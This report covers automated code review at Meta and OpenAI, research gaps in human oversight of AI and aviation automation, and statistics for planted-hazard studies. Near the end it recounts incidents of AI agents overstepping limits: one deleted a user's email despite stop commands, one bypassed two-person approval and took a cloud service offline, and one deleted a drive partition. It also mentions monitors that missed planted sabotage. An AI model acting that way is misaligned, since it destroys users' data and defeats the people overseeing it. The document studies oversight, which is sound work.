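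Meta sets the risk level as a percentile and adjusts it by source. By default, only the safest 5% of changes by human authors qualify. For automated sources, the limit is generally 20%, or 50% for those with a good record. An established type of AI task must have caused no incidents in the past 60 days and produced a minimum number of changes. The minimum matters because, by the no-failure formula used for driverless cars, 300 changes without an incident can only rule out an incident rate above about 1%.

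The company also raised RADAR's threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile, so the safest half of changes could qualify instead of the safest quarter. RADAR's approval rate then reached 60%. In total, RADAR had reviewed about 535,000 changes and put about 332,000 of them into use. Programmers later reversed those changes a third as often as others, and those changes caused incidents a fiftieth as often.

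RADAR selects low-risk changes and leaves the riskier ones to human reviewers, so those ratios don't show that it reviews code better than people do. Adams and colleagues give an example of a risk score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Even before any review, the flagged changes would cause incidents 13.5 times as often as the rest.

The results also do not show that raising the threshold was safe. The incident rate covers all the changes RADAR reviewed, both before and after the increase. The useful figure would be the rate for only the changes that Meta newly allowed, those between the 25th and 50th percentiles. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that other parts of the system may have changed at the same time. The record does support the claim that a large company can automate the review of many routine changes without a high rate of incidents among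 them.

PyTorch, an open-source AI programming project, has adopted the idea with a tighter limit. Its May 2026 plan restricted automatic approval to maintainers who could already approve changes to the same files (PyTorch, 2026). InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that the resulting system is now in use.

### An AI that can block engineers

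In December 2025, OpenAI reported that an AI reviewed every pull request inside the company. In September 2026, Four Signals' *OpenAI gave an AI the power to block its own engineers' code* (2026) reported, summarizing an article in The New Stack, that an AI security review at OpenAI could stop any engineer's change without a human decision.

Letting an automated system block code changes is safer than letting it approve them. If RADAR wrongly approves a change, faulty code reaches users, whereas an engineer only loses time if OpenAI's reviewer wrongly blocks one. Either system can miss a flaw, and the consequences then depend on whether a person also reads the code.

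OpenAI tuned its earlier reviewer to raise fewer false alarms, even if it missed more problems, because engineers stop using a tool that wastes their time. That was reasonable for a reviewer that assisted people, but it becomes riskier if they read less of the code because the machine has already checked it. Trębacz reports in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that 80% of engineers' reactions to the reviewer were positive. Those reactions can't measure how many flaws went unnoticed. Trębacz also warns that developers may rely on the reviewer too much.

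AI review also doesn't necessarily reduce the workload of human reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company, in which those who used AI review had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of changes. Teams with the most changes may be the most likely to use AI review, which could hide a benefit. Developers rated other measures as more useful, including more time for reviewing and having authors check their own work before submitting it. Human reviewers were also moving towards questions of design and intent, such as whether to build the feature at all.

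## Research agendas and the studies still missing, 2018 to 2026

Companies now let AI approve code changes and agents' commands, but nobody has published how many dangerous actions these AI reviewers miss in ordinary work. Expert bodies have called for research on such questions since 2018, when the National Academies listed ten high-priority projects for the in-time aviation safety system. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), written for the US military, set out 57 objectives for a 15-year period. The Singapore Consensus of 2026, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, sets priorities for AI safety research and has a companion report on managing AI agents.

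| Request | Progress by December 2026 | Relevant work |
|---|---|---|
| Faster responses to aviation hazards (2018) | Partly met | ACAS Xa, automatic TCAS responses |
| Ways to measure and build operators' trust (2018) | Partly met | Radar study of how pilots respond to TCAS |
| Certification of systems that keep learning (2018) | Barely started | EASA guidance, for models that stop learning before approval |
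| Better ways for people and AI to share a task (2022) | Partly met | Experiments on routing and assisted review |
| Ways for a supervisor to regain awareness quickly (2022) | Mostly left alone | Research on adaptive automation |
| Checks on AI that oversees other AI (2026) | Partly met | Audits of models trained to sabotage |
| Evidence for relaxing approval of agents' actions (2026) | Rules proposed but not tested | Proposals based on approval rates |

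### What aviation still lacks

The National Academies illustrated the need for faster mitigation with Asiana Airlines flight 214, which hit a sea wall at San Francisco in July 2013. The airline required a stable approach by 500 feet, but the crew didn't start to abandon the landing until about 100 feet. An in-time system could have detected the problem at 500 feet and either advised the crew to climb away or started the climb itself. NASA has since begun analysing what leads to unstable approaches, which helps with monitoring and assessing. The automatic responses available on airliners, such as those to TCAS alerts, each deal with a narrow kind of hazard.

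The same project was to work out how a system should decide, case by case, whether a person, a machine or both should handle a problem. Researchers have since tested this kind of routing on fact-checking and AI safety questions, but with members of the public rather than pilots or controllers.

The committee wanted operators to trust a system only as much as its abilities justify. Its example of too little trust was anti-lock brakes, which drivers were slow to accept because using them properly conflicted with their training. Familiarity mostly solved that problem, but the committee doubted it would be enough for a system that acts in many different situations, and suggested introducing one capability at a time. The radar study of TCAS measures how often pilots comply, but it can't separate distrust from slow reactions or lack of practice.

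Certification has made the least progress. Under aviation software standards, a system should always respond the same way to the same input. A system that keeps learning may later respond differently from how it did when regulators tested it. Engineers can freeze it before certification, but then it stops adapting. ACAS Xa avoids the problem because engineers calculate its table of advice in advance. The committee wanted methods for certifying a system continuously or in blocks of updates, but regulators still have no general method.

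### Human supervisors and AI overseers

The 2022 National Academies committee expected AI to remain inadequate for working alone in many complex situations. That forecast now looks wrong for software, where AI agents do long tasks and classifiers approve most of their actions. The committee also warned that people can't independently judge an AI's recommendations, because the AI's accuracy affects their decisions. The 2026 experiments on safety questions support this warning, since people corrected fewer of a model's errors when they had AI help.

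The committee also wanted ways to help a supervisor notice an unusual event and quickly understand it. It assumed the supervisor would be busy with something else, so a clearer display would help only after something had drawn their attention. Claude Code's auto mode has a rule for when to call the user back, but no one has published measurements of how well users then understand the situation. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes suitable measures, including how long people take to respond and to regain competent control, and what the agent does in the meantime.

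The Singapore Consensus identifies a newer gap. Developers increasingly use AI to evaluate and oversee other AI, but nobody has verified that the AI overseers are trustworthy. The audits with planted saboteurs are a good first test, and so is the case of the monitor that missed most of a break-in until researchers removed the model's reasoning. Both cover only problems that researchers had thought of or already found.

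### Describing who oversees what

Comparing results from different workplaces requires a consistent description of who does what. The framework by Gaube and colleagues separates the task, which people may do with an AI's help, from the oversight of that task, and divides oversight into three layers.

In their air traffic control example, AI predicts traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, warns of conflicts between aircraft and recommends new flight paths.

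| Layer | Who oversees | What they monitor | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Controllers and supervisors | Alerts, radar, aircraft movements and workload | Reject or change a recommendation, or switch off a faulty function |
| Systemic | Senior controllers, engineers and developers | Logs, error patterns and replays of incidents | Correct or retrain the AI |
| Compliance | Safety and compliance staff | Audits and incident reports | Demand changes or suspend the system |

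A controller both uses the AI and oversees it. The framework's template therefore has entries for each person's authority, the information they receive and the ways oversight could fail. In this example, oversight could fail because the workload is heavy or because people are confused about whether the controller or the supervisor is responsible. At Überlingen, a completed template could have shown that the controller received no information about TCAS advisories.

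Gaube and colleagues also applied the template to hiring, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two overseers might each leave a problem for the other to handle. These examples show that teams can use the template to find gaps on paper. Testing whether it reduces harm would require comparing teams that use it with similar teams that don't.

### Four studies

| Study | Question | Design | Measure | Main difficulty |
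|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted hazards | How many hazards do reviewers miss in ordinary work? | Mix known hazards with real cases and block them before they can do harm | Miss rate, with false alarms on real cases | Planting makes hazards more common, which can change how people search |
| Staggered handover | Does giving a task to a machine make the work safer? | Introduce the machine at different sites in random order | Incidents, near misses and planted hazards caught | Serious incidents are rare |
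| Skills after a break | What can people still do after months without practice? | Randomly assign people to breaks of different lengths, then test them without the machine | Hazards found and time to a correct response | Withholding practice can be unsafe |
| Incident records | Who notices a hazard first, and who stops it? | Record both for every incident and near miss | Shares noticed and stopped by people and by machines | Hazards that nobody notices leave no record |

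### How many hazards to plant

Hospitals have already tried planting hazards. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, radiologists missed 30% of the cancers that researchers had slipped into routine breast screening, but only 12% of the same cancers in a test where half the cases were cancer. *The message matters* cites many laboratory experiments with the same pattern. A test with many hazards can therefore make reviewers look much better than they are in normal work.

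Suppose a company wants to know whether showing reviewers an AI's recommendation raises their miss rate on dangerous agent actions from 10% to 15%. This is close to the difference between unaided people and people with subtask help on the dangerous robot instructions. The company randomly assigns reviewers to see requests with or without the recommendation. If the two miss rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of planted hazards needed in each group is approximately

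*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding one that does. For rates of 10% and 15%, the required sample size is 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 682 hazards per group.

| Miss rates to tell apart | Planted hazards per group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 196 |
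| 10% and 15% | 682 |
| 10% and 12% | 3,834 |

A much smaller study would estimate the miss rate only roughly. If reviewers missed 12 of 100 planted hazards, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 20%.

If each reviewer checks 100 requests a day and the company plants one hazard per 1,000 requests, a reviewer will see 17 hazards in 170 working days. About 40 reviewers per group would be enough if they were all equally careful. But some are more careful than others, so 17 answers from one person provide less information than 17 answers from different people. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*, where *k* is the number of hazards per reviewer and *ρ* is the correlation among one reviewer's results. If *ρ* is 0.05, the company needs 1.8 times as many hazards, or about 1,230 per group, and about 72 reviewers to check them.

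Planting one hazard per 100 requests would finish the study in 17 days. But if real hazards occur once in 1,000 requests, reviewers would see 11 times as many hazards as usual. Planting one per 1,000 would only double the number, so the slower rate is better if the company can wait.

The software must stop a planted action from running even if the reviewer approves it. Managers should also avoid ranking individuals by the results, because a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. The study can measure only how well people catch the kinds of hazards somebody thought to plant.

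### Staggering a handover

If the Polish colonoscopy centres had introduced AI three months apart, in random order, the centres still waiting would have provided the comparison group that the study lacked. Four centres are too few for random order to balance their differences, but a hospital chain or software company may have dozens of sites or teams. For example, Meta could have raised RADAR's threshold for a random half of its teams first.

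Counting serious incidents usually isn't enough. If twenty sites average two a year each, the expected annual total is 40. A handover that reduced the risk by a quarter would lower it to 30, but chance alone can easily move a count of 40 that far. The sites should therefore also count near misses and planted hazards. They need to keep the same version of the machine throughout or record each update, since otherwise the last site may be testing a different product from the first.

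### Testing skills after a break

Researchers could assign people to breaks of zero, three, six or twelve months from doing a task by hand. Each person should take the main test only once, because taking it gives them practice. The test should include rare, difficult cases, because those are when people are most likely to have to take over. For work that could hurt someone, simulators would be safer than real cases.

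A second test after a week of practice would help show whether any decline came mostly from losing the habit of looking carefully, which people would probably recover quickly, or from a deeper loss of skill, which would probably take longer to recover. The 2022 committee cited research in which periods of manual work helped people keep their skills. Researchers still need to find out how much practice particular safety jobs require, and whether practice on easy cases helps with hard ones.

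### Who noticed and who stopped it

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. This suggests that automated monitors detect many incidents, but far from all of them. The figure doesn't cover who stopped the incidents.

Public databases contain even less of this information. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 695 incidents from two databases, neither of which records how much autonomy the agent had, how many actions it took after the last human input, or whether anyone could undo the result. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) does record autonomy and safeguards, but its analysis leaves out the privileges of agents' tools because too few records include them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends collecting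 activity logs and details of the tools an agent used, which would help investigators establish the order of events.

Noticing a problem and stopping it need separate entries. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which a director at Meta saw OpenClaw, an AI agent, start deleting her email. The stop commands she sent from her phone didn't work, so she had to get to her computer to end the process. By then the agent had deleted more than 200 messages.

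Recording every person and automated monitor that independently noticed an incident, not only the first, can help estimate how many incidents went unnoticed. Suppose monitors find 60 incidents, people find 50, and 30 are on both lists. Together they found 80. If the two searches are independent, the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 30 = 100, so both missed about 20. The true number missed would probably be higher, because people and machines tend to find the same easy cases.

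### Relaxing approval on a good record

The Singapore companion report recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) describes a common path in which an agent first only makes proposals, then needs approval for important actions, and finally acts alone within set limits. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing tool that is partway along this path. Its agent can edit files in the user's own folders but needs approval to submit any job. The developers would let it resubmit repaired jobs unattended only after evidence that it could do so without human correction.

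Supporters of this approach have a good case. Removing routine requests reduces approval fatigue and lets people concentrate on the important ones. A record of how an agent has handled one type of action is also better evidence than a general impression of the agent.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) discusses a rule from an article by Bala Priya C. Under this rule, a type of action can run unattended once people approve about 95% of its proposals without changes, but irreversible or far-reaching actions always need approval. No measurements support the 95% threshold.

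Approval rates are a poor test because they depend on the reviewers as well as the agent. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, Claude Code users were already accepting 93% of requests, which is close to the threshold, yet the paid testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands. A 95% success rate is also low for long jobs. If each step independently has a 95% chance of being right, a 20-step job has only a 36% chance of being free of mistakes.

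Critics mainly object that a record made up mostly of common situations is weak evidence about rare or new ones. By the formula for failure-free evidence, ruling out a disaster rate of one in 100,000 actions would take about 300,000 clean actions, all under similar conditions. Wang and colleagues describe how Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug in December 2025. The agent bypassed the usual two-person approval and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. A long record of successful fixes with ordinary access would not have tested that situation.

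Relaxing approval can also weaken the human backup, much as Bainbridge warned in 1983. The National Academies call this the automation conundrum.

The objection is convincing for irreversible actions and new conditions, but it is a weak argument for having people approve every routine action, since they catch few of the dangerous actions. Developers could first plant hazards to test whether reviewers catch them, then relax approvals for frequent actions that are easy to undo. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends demanding more reliability as autonomy increases and repeating tests regularly, because reliability can decline unnoticed. An agent should also return to an earlier stage when its model, tools or access change, and stay there until it has a new track record.

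Developers would still have to decide which actions are easy to undo, and a task's name does not reliably show this. Wang and colleagues report that Google's Antigravity agent, while clearing one project's cache, deleted a user's entire drive partition with a command that bypassed the recycle bin. Permission should therefore depend on what a command can reach and whether a working backup exists, even if the agent has safely completed the same kind of task many times.
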